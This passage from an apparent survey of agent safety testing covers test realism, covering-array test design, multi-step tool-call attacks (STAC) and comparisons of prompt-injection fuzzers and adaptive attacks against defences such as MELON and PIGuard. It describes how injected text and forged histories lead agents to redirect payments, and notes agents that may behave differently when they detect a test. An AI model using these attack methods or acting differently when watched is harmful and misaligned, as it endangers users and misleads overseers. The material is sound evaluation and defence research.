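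Simulated tools are also tidier than real ones. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their environments don't fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real work, and Zhou and colleagues say theirs don't fully reproduce large codebases, websites and file stores. Naik and colleagues ran their agents on LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara, which developers use for real products (several of the researchers work for Vectara). Their harness was therefore realistic, but a language model still wrote the tools' outputs.

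Some of the scenarios contain signs that they are tests. In the building-permit example, the tool that closes the permit is called `apply_context_based_state_update`, a name that a real permit system would be unlikely to use. Another 12 scenarios referred to channels and tasks that didn't exist. Some agents reported the problem, while others made up a substitute. Dingeto and Leeney rewrote these scenarios with identifiers containing the word "redteam", a term for people who attack a system to test it. Rates moved by no more than three points afterward, but the rewrite changed several things at once, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the word.

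In PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, and o4-mini's rate of choosing them rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools did the same thing and the warnings about their consequences stayed in place. A dangerous-sounding name differs from a sign that the scenario is a test, but if one label can change the rate this much, wording that a generator adds by accident could too.

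The direction of the error is hard to predict. An agent that detects signs of a test may act more carefully than usual, so the test understates the risk. It may also treat the money as fake and do something it would otherwise refuse, in which case the test overstates the risk. People's ratings of realism can't rule out these errors, because a model may detect patterns that people miss. A tester could run the same scenarios with and without the suspicious names and compare the failure rates. Models could also recognize scenarios from their training data, so Dingeto and Leeney keep theirs private to prevent developers from training on them by accident.

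Some tests deliberately put models under pressure rather than aim for realism. Sehwag and colleagues argue that well-trained models rarely choose a harmful tool in neutral conditions, so a test needs pressure to reveal differences between them. The results are evidence of how models behave under that pressure. To apply them to its own agent, a company would need to know how often the agent faces similar pressure.

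Jia and colleagues propose making the tests more realistic in steps. They would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulation, then run selected scenarios on test copies of real applications, and finally try a few in monitored work where a person approves any serious action. Running the same scenario several times in the simulation and several times on a test copy would also measure how much the simulation affects the failure rate.

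## Combinatorial design of tool-call tests

In combinatorial testing, the tester first lists the conditions that might matter, called factors, and the values each one can take. A program then picks a small set of test cases that includes every combination of a chosen size, such as every pair of values from two different factors. If a language model writes 30 scenarios instead, the model's output determines what varies, and the tester finds out afterwards which situations are missing.

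A tester might choose six factors for the invoice assistant:

- Delegation: the employee gives the supplier and the amount, gives only the supplier, or leaves every choice to the assistant.
- Untrusted text: the attacker's text is in the email, in the PDF or in the supplier's record.
- Namesake: the records do or don't contain a second Harlow Paper.
- Lookup error: `look_up_supplier` does or doesn't fail.
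- Amount: the invoice is or isn't over the limit for payments without a manager's approval.
- Memory: the assistant does or doesn't have a stored note about Harlow Paper from an earlier task.

Two factors with three values and four with two make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations.

### Nine tests for 81 pairs

A *t*-way combination fixes the values of *t* factors and leaves the others open. "Untrusted text in the PDF, and the lookup fails" is a two-way combination, or pair. The six factors have 81 pairs. Nine combine delegation with the place of the text, 48 combine one of those two factors with a yes/no factor, and 24 combine two yes/no factors.

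A covering array of strength *t* is a set of tests in which every *t*-way combination appears at least once. Each test of the invoice assistant contains 15 pairs, so a few well-chosen tests can cover all 81. These nine do:

| Test | Employee specifies | Untrusted text | Namesake | Lookup error | Over limit | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier and amount | Email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
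| 2 | Supplier and amount | PDF | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Supplier and amount | Record | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Supplier only | Email | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | Supplier only | PDF | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | Supplier only | Record | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Nothing | Email | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Nothing | PDF | No | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | Nothing | Record | Yes | No | No | No |

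For any two columns after the first, every possible pair of values appears in at least one row. A set with fewer than nine rows would miss some pairs, because delegation and the place of the text alone form nine pairs, and each row contains only one of them.

But test 6 puts the untrusted text in the supplier's record and also makes the lookup fail, so the assistant never reads the text. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*, call a rule against such combinations a constraint. They found that only 32% of studies on generating combinatorial tests included any way of handling constraints. Here, moving the lookup error from test 6 to test 4 removes the impossible pair, and the nine tests still cover the other 80 pairs.

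One condition can hide another even when every combination is possible. If the assistant correctly stops to ask for approval because the amount is over the limit, the run doesn't show whether it would have paid the wrong Harlow Paper. A tester therefore has to check in the traces whether the assistant faced both conditions in a pair.

### Failures that need few factors

Testing only pairs of factors makes sense if most failures involve no more than two. Wu and colleagues explain that covering arrays work because, if no failure involves more than *t* factors, covering every *t*-way combination is effectively equivalent to testing every possible combination.

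The evidence for this premise comes from ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier analyses of fault reports. Testing every pair of factor values would have found over 70% of the faults, and testing every three-way combination would have found about 90%. Nearly all the faults could be triggered by a combination of six or fewer factors. *TestifAI* (2026), which deals with deep-learning systems, treats the premise as an assumption of its method.

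The invoice assistant could easily have a failure that depends on three factors. For example, it might pay the attacker only when the employee leaves every choice to it, two suppliers match, and text in the PDF indicates which account to use. Each pair of these conditions appears in at least one of the nine tests, but no test has all three. The nine tests cover 162 of the 248 three-way combinations. Covering all 248 would take at least 18 tests, because delegation, the place of the text and any yes/no factor together have 18 combinations.

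The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the situation into factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If the tester merged delegation and the place of the text into one factor with nine values, covering every pair would mean testing each of the nine values with both values of a yes/no factor, which again takes at least 18 tests. A condition that the tester never lists, such as an invoice in a foreign currency, is not covered at any strength.

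The closest evidence on how factors interact in agents concerns ability rather than safety. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 on/off combinations of five parts of an agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On a question-answering benchmark with a small, older model, a formula that added up a separate effect for each part explained 92% of the variation in scores. Including effects for every pair of parts made the formula worse at predicting combinations that were not used to fit it.

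This suggests that single factors account for most of the differences in score, but Liu also found interactions. Some parts that lowered the score in one combination raised it in another, and one group of three seemed to help more than its pairs would predict, though Liu calls that result exploratory. Adding reflection to tools lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.072 and raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount, so test designs may need to include the model as a factor too.

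Rare violations are also hard to detect from average scores. If the assistant pays an attacker only under one three-way combination, its average score on ordinary tasks would hardly change.

As of October 2026, no paper on arXiv appears to apply covering arrays to agents' tool calls. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* uses a related design to reorder the answers to multiple-choice questions, but it tests GPT-3.5 Turbo without tools. *Combinatorial test design model creation using large language models* uses language models to draft the factors and values, which could make combinatorial testing easier to apply to an agent.

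*AdaT²* (2026) tests conversational agents, such as a banking assistant, by combining 126 statements about how an agent should behave with 91 instructions for changing a test, for example by altering a value in the user's request. A covering array doesn't help here because, with only two factors, covering every pair means trying all 11,466 combinations, and each run is limited to 400. *AdaT²* therefore picks statements for their novelty and uses earlier results to choose which instructions to try next.

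### Repeats weaken the saving

Reducing 144 tests to nine relies on a failure occurring whenever its conditions are present, but agents fail less consistently than that. By the formula in the first section, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a violation that occurs in 10% of runs. Running each of the nine tests 29 times takes 261 runs, more than running all 144 combinations once.

Repeating all 144 combinations 29 times would take 4,176 runs, so the nine tests still need only a sixteenth as many. But that comparison favours the covering array, because a tester who wants to find bad pairs doesn't need to repeat identical tests. Each pair of a delegation style and a place for the text appears in 16 of the 144 combinations, so running every combination once tests that pair 16 times, with different values of the other factors.

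Suppose the violation needs one such pair and no other condition. The table shows the chance of seeing it at least once.

| Plan | Runs | If the pair always causes the violation | If it does so in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tests, once each | 9 | 100% | 10.0% |
| Nine combinations chosen at random | 9 | 65.4% | 9.6% |
| All 144 combinations, once each | 144 | 100% | 81.5% |
| Nine tests, 29 times each | 261 | 100% | 95.3% |
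| 261 combinations chosen at random | 261 | Over 99.9% | 94.6% |
| All 144 combinations, twice each | 288 | 100% | 96.6% |

If a pair always causes a failure, the covering array is certain to reveal it, while random choice has a 65.4% chance. If the pair causes a failure in half of the runs that contain it, repeating each test in the array five times gives a 96.9% chance of seeing the failure, and the same number of random runs gives 92.4%. If it causes a failure in only 10% of those runs, the array's advantage almost disappears, because detecting the failure takes so many runs that random choice is very unlikely to miss the pair.

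Random tests also cover many combinations of three or more factor values that the nine tests leave out. The array's remaining advantage is that the tester has to build and check only nine environments and nine oracles. That advantage is small if a program can set up all 144 from the list of factors. Repeating the nine tests also gives a failure rate for each one, which single runs of different tests can't provide.

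*Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) studies arrays that include every combination at least λ times, and recommends them for systems whose behaviour varies between runs. For the invoice assistant, λ = 29 would still take at least 261 runs, because each of the nine pairs of delegation and place must appear 29 times. But the other factors could change between repeats, so the same number of runs would cover more three-way combinations than repeating identical tests would.

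Randomness also makes it harder to tell which combination caused a failure. Suppose the assistant pays the attacker only in test 8. Five of that test's pairs appear in no other test, including the pairing of a lookup error with an employee who specifies nothing. If a pair that can cause the violation always did so, only those five pairs could have caused it on their own. But if a pair causes a violation in only 10% of runs, a single run of each other test without a violation is little evidence against the remaining pairs in test 8.

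### Covering the order of calls

The nine tests vary the conditions of a run but not the order of the agent's tool calls. Order matters because a lookup made after a payment can at best reveal a mistake that it could have prevented if made earlier.

*Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces StateGen, which generates tasks with varied sequences of calls. An API is a set of functions that one program offers to another, and an agent's tools are often wrappers around API calls. StateGen measures adjacent transition coverage, the transition coverage described earlier. A sequence of five calls contains at most four of the 25 pairs that the invoice assistant's tools can form, so covering all 25 takes at least seven such sequences.

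StateGen builds each sequence one call at a time. For each API, the researchers write down what a call needs and what it changes. At every step, StateGen uses these rules to list the calls that would work in the current state. It picks one that forms a new pair with an earlier call, if one exists. Otherwise, it chooses at random, weighted toward calls whose pairs have appeared less often.

The pairs of calls that guide this choice can have other calls between them. StateGen links each call to the most recent call that changed something it uses. If the invoice assistant looks up Harlow Paper's account, emails a colleague and then pays, StateGen would link the lookup to the payment because the payment uses the account number. Adjacent coverage would record only "look up, then email" and "email, then pay". The link through shared data is probably more useful than the adjacent pairs for finding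 wrong payments.

StateGen then adds an if/else branch to some of the sequences to make complete programs. Language models translate each program into an ordinary request. Running the program gives the correct final state, which serves as the oracle. In three settings (a web service, a machine-learning library and a set of speech tools), StateGen covered more adjacent pairs with fewer programs than a version without the guidance. When asked to write varied programs, GPT-4.1 covered far fewer pairs than either version.

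That result supports this section's opening objection that a language model asked for variety tends to repeat itself. But Huang and colleagues measured coverage rather than failures found, and StateGen's guidance aims at nearly the same thing. Their 120-task benchmark also tests whether models can write correct sequences, but not whether they avoid harmful ones.

A tester has less control over an agent than over a program that StateGen writes. A request may require a lookup before a payment, but the agent can skip the lookup. ChainFuzzer had to edit its prompts for the same reason. Testers therefore have to use the traces, rather than the test plan, to measure which call orders were covered.

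### Harmless calls with a harmful sum

Testing every pair of consecutive calls can miss harm that needs a longer sequence. Backing up a document, deleting the original and clearing out old backups are all ordinary operations, but in that order they can leave no copy of the document. A test suite could run a backup followed by a deletion in one test, and a deletion followed by a clear-out in another, without causing harm in either.

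*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) generates chains of this kind. A language model plans two to six calls, of which only the last reveals the harm. Another model runs the chain in the test environment and repairs any call that fails. The method then writes a conversation in which the agent has already made the earlier calls, and makes up to three attempts to persuade the real agent to make the last one.

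Over 483 cases, the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, and more than 90% of the time for seven of the eight agents. These rates measure how often the agents took the last step after a history of apparent cooperation, not how often they would complete the whole chain, because the agents under test never made the earlier calls. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker could forge such a history, for instance by taking over an account.

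The attacker in these tests is the user, who knows the tools and the data in the environment. Attackers without that knowledge were much less successful. The method deliberately builds chains whose harm depends on several steps, so its results can't show what share of agents' failures need more than two steps.

They do show that the premise that failures depend on only a few factors can be wrong for sequences of calls. If the harm needs all six calls in a chain, a test must make all six in the right order and on the same data. Five tools make 19,525 sequences of two to six calls, before counting different arguments. Testing all of these is impractical, so methods that look for long chains must choose among them. STAC and SafeAudit use a language model to choose.

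### SafeAudit's chains and rules

*Who Tests the Testers?*, by Chen and colleagues, describes SafeAudit, a method for measuring how many dangerous situations a benchmark has left out. In most of SafeAudit's scenarios, a chain of tool calls goes wrong because the agent relies on something ambiguous, out of date or unchecked.

Test generation begins with the agent's tools, from which a language model lists 25 patterns, each with a chain of tool calls and the step where the agent might go wrong. The model then writes 20 test cases for each pattern, 500 in total, varying the user, the business and how much the user delegates to the agent. For example, one user might ask to confirm every payment, while another might let the agent pay without asking.

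Chen and colleagues call this enumeration, but the model generates the list by itself, so the 25 patterns may not include every pair of tools or every combination of a tool and a delegation style. A covering array would guarantee that coverage for the factors the tester listed.

SafeAudit next turns the existing benchmark into rules. For each benchmark case, a language model writes an instruction that would have prevented the unsafe behaviour. A program picks a small set of these rules that together cover all the cases, and people remove the duplicates. The experiments used 7 to 20 rules per environment.

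The agent then runs the 500 new cases with these rules in its standing instructions. The uncovered rate is

cases still unsafe after trying the rules / all generated cases.

Suppose the invoice assistant's benchmark contains only attacks that redirect money to unknown accounts. Its rule might be to pay only accounts in the supplier records. A new case with two Harlow Papers could still end in a wrong payment, because both accounts are in the records. SafeAudit would count that case as uncovered.

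This avoids a difficult judgment about whether two scenarios are similar. If the old rule prevents the new failure, the benchmark already covers it for practical purposes, however different the two scenarios sound. But the uncovered rate is a share of the cases SafeAudit wrote, not of all the ways an agent could fail, so a generator that wrote the same uncovered case 500 times would get a rate of 100%.

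The rate also depends on how SafeAudit applies the rules. According to the text, it adds them one after another, but the published algorithm tries each rule separately and removes a case after a single safe verdict. Suppose a case leads to a violation in 90% of runs and none of the rules helps. If the runs are independent, the case has a 48% chance of surviving seven rules and a 28% chance of surviving twelve. Random variation can therefore make a benchmark look more complete, and this effect grows with the number of rules. But trying rules separately could also raise the rate, because preventing some failures might take two rules together.

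### SafeAudit's results against SIRAJ

Chen and colleagues tested SafeAudit on four environments from each of three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers everyday tasks, AgentHarm covers harmful requests, and ToolSafety covers the misuse of outside tools. They compared it with SIRAJ, which starts from a broad risk instead of a chain of tools, and with a simple prompt that asks for failures directly.

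Each cell gives SIRAJ's uncovered rate and then SafeAudit's, in percent.

| Benchmark and environment | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, email | 40.0 / 56.4 | 43.4 / 52.2 | 18.2 / 27.8 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, health | 21.8 / 69.6 | 30.6 / 62.0 | 16.4 / 18.2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, travel | 46.4 / 51.8 | 40.4 / 63.2 | 17.2 / 21.4 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, social media | 24.2 / 63.4 | 31.2 / 58.8 | 6.4 / 11.0 |
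| AgentHarm, drugs | 4.8 / 18.6 | 10.4 / 8.6 | 6.6 / 12.2 |
| AgentHarm, financial | 11.9 / 12.8 | 6.6 / 8.0 | 8.2 / 16.8 |
| AgentHarm, harassment | 9.5 / 14.2 | 5.2 / 10.4 | 12.6 / 12.2 |
| AgentHarm, social media | 21.4 / 18.0 | 4.4 / 6.4 | 18.4 / 19.6 |
| ToolSafety, e-commerce | 57.6 / 58.2 | 12.6 / 24.6 | 27.2 / 29.8 |
| ToolSafety, web search | 21.4 / 41.6 | 6.8 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 10.2 |
| ToolSafety, utility | 58.2 / 78.0 | 23.4 / 30.2 | 50.0 / 34.6 |
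| ToolSafety, video | 42.9 / 62.2 | 18.0 / 28.8 | 13.0 / 14.4 |

SafeAudit has a higher rate than SIRAJ in 31 of the 36 cells, although Chen and colleagues write that it leads consistently. SIRAJ does better on AgentHarm's social-media cases with GPT-4o-mini, on drugs and web search with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and on harassment and utility with Llama. Its lead is large only on utility, at 15.4 points. The simple prompt has a lower rate than SafeAudit in every cell.

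When Chen and colleagues changed the order of the rules, the rates for GPT-4o-mini on Agent-SafetyBench had standard deviations of 5.2 to 8.8 points, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. This casts doubt on the 5.4-point lead over SIRAJ on travel, but not on the 47.8-point lead on health.

SafeAudit also has an advantage on this measure because its prompt includes an instruction, absent from the simple prompt, to avoid failures that simple rules would prevent. The version of SIRAJ tested here apparently writes each case once, without the step that revises cases the agent refuses. The comparison is therefore better evidence for SafeAudit as a complete method than for the claim that building cases from tool chains caused the gain.

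According to the abstract, SafeAudit finds more than 20% residual unsafe behaviour across the three benchmarks. The rate exceeds 20% in 19 of the 36 cells, none of them for AgentHarm, and averages 31.4% over all 36.

Llama, the smallest of the three models, often has the lowest rates, but it may not be safer, because an agent that fails to finish a chain of calls may never reach the dangerous step. On harmless tasks without the extra rules, Llama completed 56% to 72%, while GPT-4o-mini completed 84% to 92%.

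Some of the failures are nonetheless meaningfully new. In one case, the agent replied to the correct invoice email but took the payment link from another, possibly malicious, email thread. Chen and colleagues classify failures by five mechanisms, such as ambiguity or outdated information, and four positions, such as retrieving data or checking an action afterwards. They add a description of the scenario to each of the 20 combinations. In most environments, more than half of SafeAudit's uncovered cases had no match in the benchmark.

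That grid is close to a combinatorial design, but SafeAudit uses it to sort cases after generating them. A tester could instead try to generate cases for each of the 20 combinations, then report which combinations still had none.

### Newer models and the judge's error rate

Chen and colleagues also ran SafeAudit on five stronger models, in five environments from Agent-SafetyBench.

| Model | Lowest uncovered rate | Highest uncovered rate |
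|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.8% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.8% | 46.4% |

GPT-5's rates are close to the judge's error rate of 8.5%, and below it in three of the five environments, so many of these cases could be false alarms. If the judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe runs, the correction for judge errors described earlier would lower GPT-5's highest rate from 13.4% to 5.9%.

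The correction fits these results only roughly, because a case counts as uncovered only if it gets an unsafe verdict with every rule. If the judge's mistakes were independent, it would almost never repeat a false alarm across several verdicts. But a judge that misreads a request once may misread it every time. Some requests imply that someone has already made the necessary checks, and a judge could repeatedly mark an agent as unsafe for relying on that.

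Chen and colleagues tried a second judge, based on GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. SafeAudit still had higher rates than the simple prompt in all four environments tested, but its lead in the email environment fell from 24.6 points to 12.2. These results support ranking SafeAudit above the simple prompt more than they support the exact value of any single rate.

For GPT-5, human labels would be better evidence than another automated judge. If each environment again had 500 cases, between 33 and 67 would be uncovered, few enough for people to read them all.

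## Comparing the methods on the violations they find

Chen and colleagues could compare SafeAudit with SIRAJ because they ran both on the same agents and counted failures the same way. Few other methods have been compared like this. Most researchers report how far their own tool beat a baseline, and they choose both the baseline and the measure. A company can't tell from these results which tool would find the most violations in its own agent.

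### What a fair comparison holds equal

If the company wants to know which of two fuzzers finds more ways to make its invoice assistant pay an attacker, it must test both on the same version of the assistant, including its model, harness and defences. It should also give both fuzzers the same oracle, budget, attacking model, starting texts and knowledge of the defences, and run each search several times. A difference in any of these conditions can affect the results more than the choice of fuzzer.

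The choice of oracle alone can nearly double a score. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted two older attack methods to AgentDojo, one of them TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In TAP, one language model writes injected texts, a second scores how far the agent complied with each, and the search builds on the highest-scoring texts. AgentDojo's own checks then decide whether the attack worked. The scoring model's reported precision and accuracy imply that it counted about 98% of attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as successes, when about 51% had succeeded by AgentDojo's checks. For GPT-5, the figures were about 20% and 6%.

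A budget counted in agent runs leaves out the resources used to write the attacks. The other method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), swaps tokens in a text, using the tested model's weights to select them. A GCG search for a single test case took about 1.5 hours on one graphics processor, and a TAP search took about 0.6 hours. But TAP also needed many calls to GPT-5 to write its texts, and the hours don't include what those calls cost. A fair comparison would report the agent runs, the agent's tokens and the attacker's tokens separately.

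Changing the model that writes TAP's attacks can reverse its ranking against GCG, even when both search methods stay the same. Both methods can also produce "universal" texts, which are meant to work whatever the user asks for. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's universal texts had an ASR of 45.2% when GPT-5 wrote them and 10.7% when the smaller GPT-5-mini did. GCG, which needs no model to write its texts, reached 24.1%.

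Attacks can also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a defence that runs the agent again with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear both times. Their search had an ASR of 76% with no information about MELON and 95% with exact details of how it worked.

Most of AgentVigil's gain came from its seed corpus, the texts it starts from, so comparing it with a method that starts from one standard template mainly measures the effect of that corpus.

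### The methods side by side

The figures below come from different models and years. Each result is the main one for its method, followed by the baseline.

| Method | Target | Feedback | Oracle | What it counts | Budget | Result and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVigil | Agent that reads planted text | Success or failure | State check | Test cases that any text broke | Ten rounds of three texts | 71%; handcrafted texts 38% |
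| VeriGrey | Agent that reads planted text | Success and tool calls | State check | Attacker's tasks completed at least once | 100 runs per user task | 70.7%; the authors' own black-box fuzzer 37.7% |
| AutoDojo | Agent that reads planted text | Number of successes | State check | Test cases in which the final text worked | Six rounds | 52.4%; best of four earlier attacks 23.1% |
| AutoPI | Agent that reads planted text | A judge's reading of the trace | State check | Techniques that worked | Up to 529 attempts per case | 31 of 34; PIMiner 22 |
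| ChainFuzzer | Chains of tools | Trace and refusals | Check at the sink | Vulnerabilities | 120.8 million tokens | 365; without building chains 63 |
| AgentFuzz | Single calls to a sink | Functions that ran | Reports confirmed by hand | Vulnerabilities | Five minutes per call | 34; random choice of requests 26 |
| ToFu | A tool without the agent | New code reached | Rules from the tool's description | Bugs | 60 seconds per search | 253; no direct baseline |
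| SIRAJ | Agent in a simulated environment | Traces of refused cases | Whether the planned bad outcome occurred | Refused cases that failed after a rewrite | Three rewrites per case | 45.6%; without traces 37.8% |
| SafeAudit | Gaps in a benchmark | None | Language-model judge | Cases still unsafe under the benchmark's rules | 500 cases | 31.4% on average; SIRAJ lower in 31 of 36 comparisons |

Covering arrays have no row because no published test seems to have applied them to agents' tool calls.

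For ChainFuzzer, AgentFuzz and SIRAJ, the baseline is the same tool with a part removed. This comparison shows whether the part is useful, but not whether the tool finds more violations than other tools.

### One assistant, four scores

The units in the table don't convert into one another. Suppose an invoice assistant pays an attacker in 10% of runs, whatever the test case, and each run is independent of the others. Four testers each measure this assistant, then measure it again with twice the budget.

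| Measure | What the tester does | Average result | With twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Runs 40 test cases once each | 10% | 10% |
| Injection task success rate | Makes ten tries at each of four attacker's tasks | 65% | 88% |
| Uncovered rate | Writes 500 cases, of which 50 fail and an old rule would have prevented 40 | 2% | 2% |
| Vulnerabilities per million tokens | Finds one missing account check in 40 runs of 25,000 tokens each | 1 | 0.5 |

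The assistant is equally dangerous whether it scores 65% or 10%. Extra testing raises the ITSR because a task counts after a single success. It also halves the number of vulnerabilities per million tokens because there is only one fault to find. The other two measures don't change. The uncovered rate also depends on the old benchmark, so adding one more rule could bring it to zero without any change to the assistant.

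### The few direct comparisons

Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini: AgentVigil; TopicAttack, which leads gradually from the subject of the surrounding text to the attacker's instruction; and RLHammer and PISmith, which train an attacking model by rewarding it for successes. Each could run the tested agent as often as AutoDojo does in its six rounds. AutoDojo had the highest ASR against every defence except DRIFT and ROPE, and it tied with PISmith on ROPE. With no defence, AutoDojo reached 52.4%, compared with 23.1% for the best of the other attacks. Against DataFilter, it reached 33.4%, compared with 5.7%.

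The four rival adaptive attacks scored surprisingly low, much worse than AgentDojo's fixed attack, which uses a ready-made text from the benchmark and involves no search. The fixed attack succeeded in 58.6% of the same cases with no defence and 12.6% with DataFilter. The budget may have been too small to train an attacking model, or the rivals may have needed more tuning than they got. AutoDojo also had better starting texts, since its search began with the output of existing attacks, including TopicAttack and RLHammer.

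When Damianakis and Psounis later compared AutoDojo with AutoPI and two other attackers, AutoDojo had the lowest ASR. They tested a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other. But in both papers the researchers ran the competing tools themselves, and their own tool did best on the measure they cared about most. People usually have more practice with their own tool, and more reason to keep working until it performs well.

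This problem is worse in VeriGrey's comparison, because the fuzzer it outperformed was a simpler version of AgentVigil that Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves. If they had reimplemented AgentVigil in full, they could have repeated its published test on o3-mini to check that their version performed as well as the original. The attacker and the tested agent also used the same model, so the differences between models are hard to interpret.

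They ran each campaign once. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a 33-point average gap across 97 user tasks, even without repeats.

Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times with different random seeds, using 80 test cases from AgentDojo, and tried every resulting text six times. Against GPT-5, TAP's universal texts and the texts it wrote for one test case at a time had similar average ASRs, 4.7% and 4.5%. But the universal texts succeeded at least once in 30% of the cases and the tailored ones in only about 14%, so the tailored texts succeeded more reliably in the cases where they worked at all.

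The universal texts also took only four searches to cover all 80 cases, while tailoring took four searches for each case, or 320. At the average times that Hofer and colleagues give, that is about 10 hours of searching compared with 192. But TAP developed the universal texts on three of AgentDojo's environments, and in the fourth, travel, they never succeeded against GPT-5.

One side experiment suggests that a more complicated method may not work better. It compared GCG with a version that picks which tokens to swap at random instead of calculating them, with everything else kept the same. On Slack and Workspace tasks with Qwen3-4B, the random version had an ASR of about 33% and the original about 25%. GCG's main distinguishing feature, its access to the model's weights, brought no visible benefit on these tasks.

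### Automated search and human attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the only one of these comparisons that includes human attackers. Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get answers that a model should refuse). They used four kinds of attack: a gradient method based on GCG, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

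Nasr and colleagues tested each defence only with the attacks they expected to work best. Eight defences faced the search and the human competitors, three faced reinforcement learning alone, and one faced reinforcement learning and the gradient method. On that last defence, the two methods reached 98% and 96%, too close to rank them. The researchers say their results don't compare the defences with one another.

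The search and the human competitors had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of an AgentDojo task, an attacker's goal, a model and a defence. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, with up to 800 attempts at each. At least one competitor succeeded in every scenario.

People had broken all 29 scenarios, so the search, with its ASR of 69%, missed nine. Testers can rarely estimate how much a search missed, because they normally don't know how many AgentDojo cases some text could break. Without the human result, a 69% ASR could have meant that the search found nearly everything there was to find.

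These results don't show that a person beats a search, because the competitors had hundreds of independent starts between them and the search had one. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would do considerably better if it were repeated, because its results varied a lot between runs. The two sides also had different information. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning but didn't know whether a defence was in place, while the search received the confidence scores of the classifiers it was meant to fool.

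For the search, ASR is the share of scenarios it broke, while in the competition's own results it is the share of submitted texts that worked. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting, compared with 28.8% in the same scenario without it. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers, because the competition rewarded short texts, which gave people who had found one that worked a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of it.

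Nasr and colleagues' search and AutoDojo were both tested against PIGuard, the injection classifier. The search reached 71% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, while AutoDojo reached 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models account for some of the difference, but the search also wrote a separate text for each user task, had hundreds of attempts and had access to the classifier's scores. AutoDojo had to find one text for many tasks and had access only to its successes. Ma and colleagues object that attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues often had a person in the loop, so other researchers can't easily repeat them. That's a fair objection to using the attacks as a benchmark, but the 71% is still better evidence that a determined attacker can get past PIGuard.

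### Standards for ordinary fuzzers

Researchers who compare ordinary fuzzers have dealt with these problems for longer. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, whose recommendations *SoK* restates, recommends choosing a relevant baseline, testing a suitable sample of programs that includes some with known bugs, and running enough trials to rule out chance. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) describes a framework for such comparisons that runs 30 trials of 24 hours each by default.

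The published test of VeriGrey against a black-box fuzzer needed at most 19,400 agent runs on one model. Running each campaign 30 times would be very expensive, because it would take up to 582,000 runs. A tester who can run only a fixed number of campaigns and wants to estimate the average difference between two fuzzers should cover many tasks before repeating any. A few repeats are still needed to measure how much each fuzzer's results vary. Claims about particular tasks, such as the three goals that only VeriGrey achieved on Gemini CLI, need many more repeats.

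The choice of starting inputs, or seeds, needs the same care. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reports that a fuzzer's performance on the same program can vary greatly with the seeds, and recommends trying several, including an empty file. For an injected text, the closest equivalent to an empty file is a plain statement of what the attacker wants, which Hofer and colleagues included as a baseline. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded in about 25% of Slack cases and almost none of the Workspace or travel cases, so some of any fuzzer's success on Slack could be achieved without fuzzing.

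A comparison can also stop too early. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* describes a fuzzer that had found no bugs in one program after six hours in an earlier study, but did better when it ran longer. The same could happen to PISmith or RLHammer, which need many successes and failures before their training has much effect. Testers can reduce this risk by plotting the violations found against the budget spent, as Nasr and colleagues did for their 29 scenarios. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much the company can spend.

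### Which method suits which question

If the company mainly worries that an outsider's text could redirect a payment, it should start with a fixed attack, which costs little to run, and then run an adaptive search with the strongest attacking model it can afford. VeriGrey's approach fits emailed invoices, where the attacker can guess the user's request, and AutoDojo's fits text that agents read for many purposes. For large payments, the company should also hire people to attack the assistant, because there were nine scenarios that only people broke. A developer who wants to train a model on the failures needs varied failures more than a high success rate, which is a reason to choose AutoPI.

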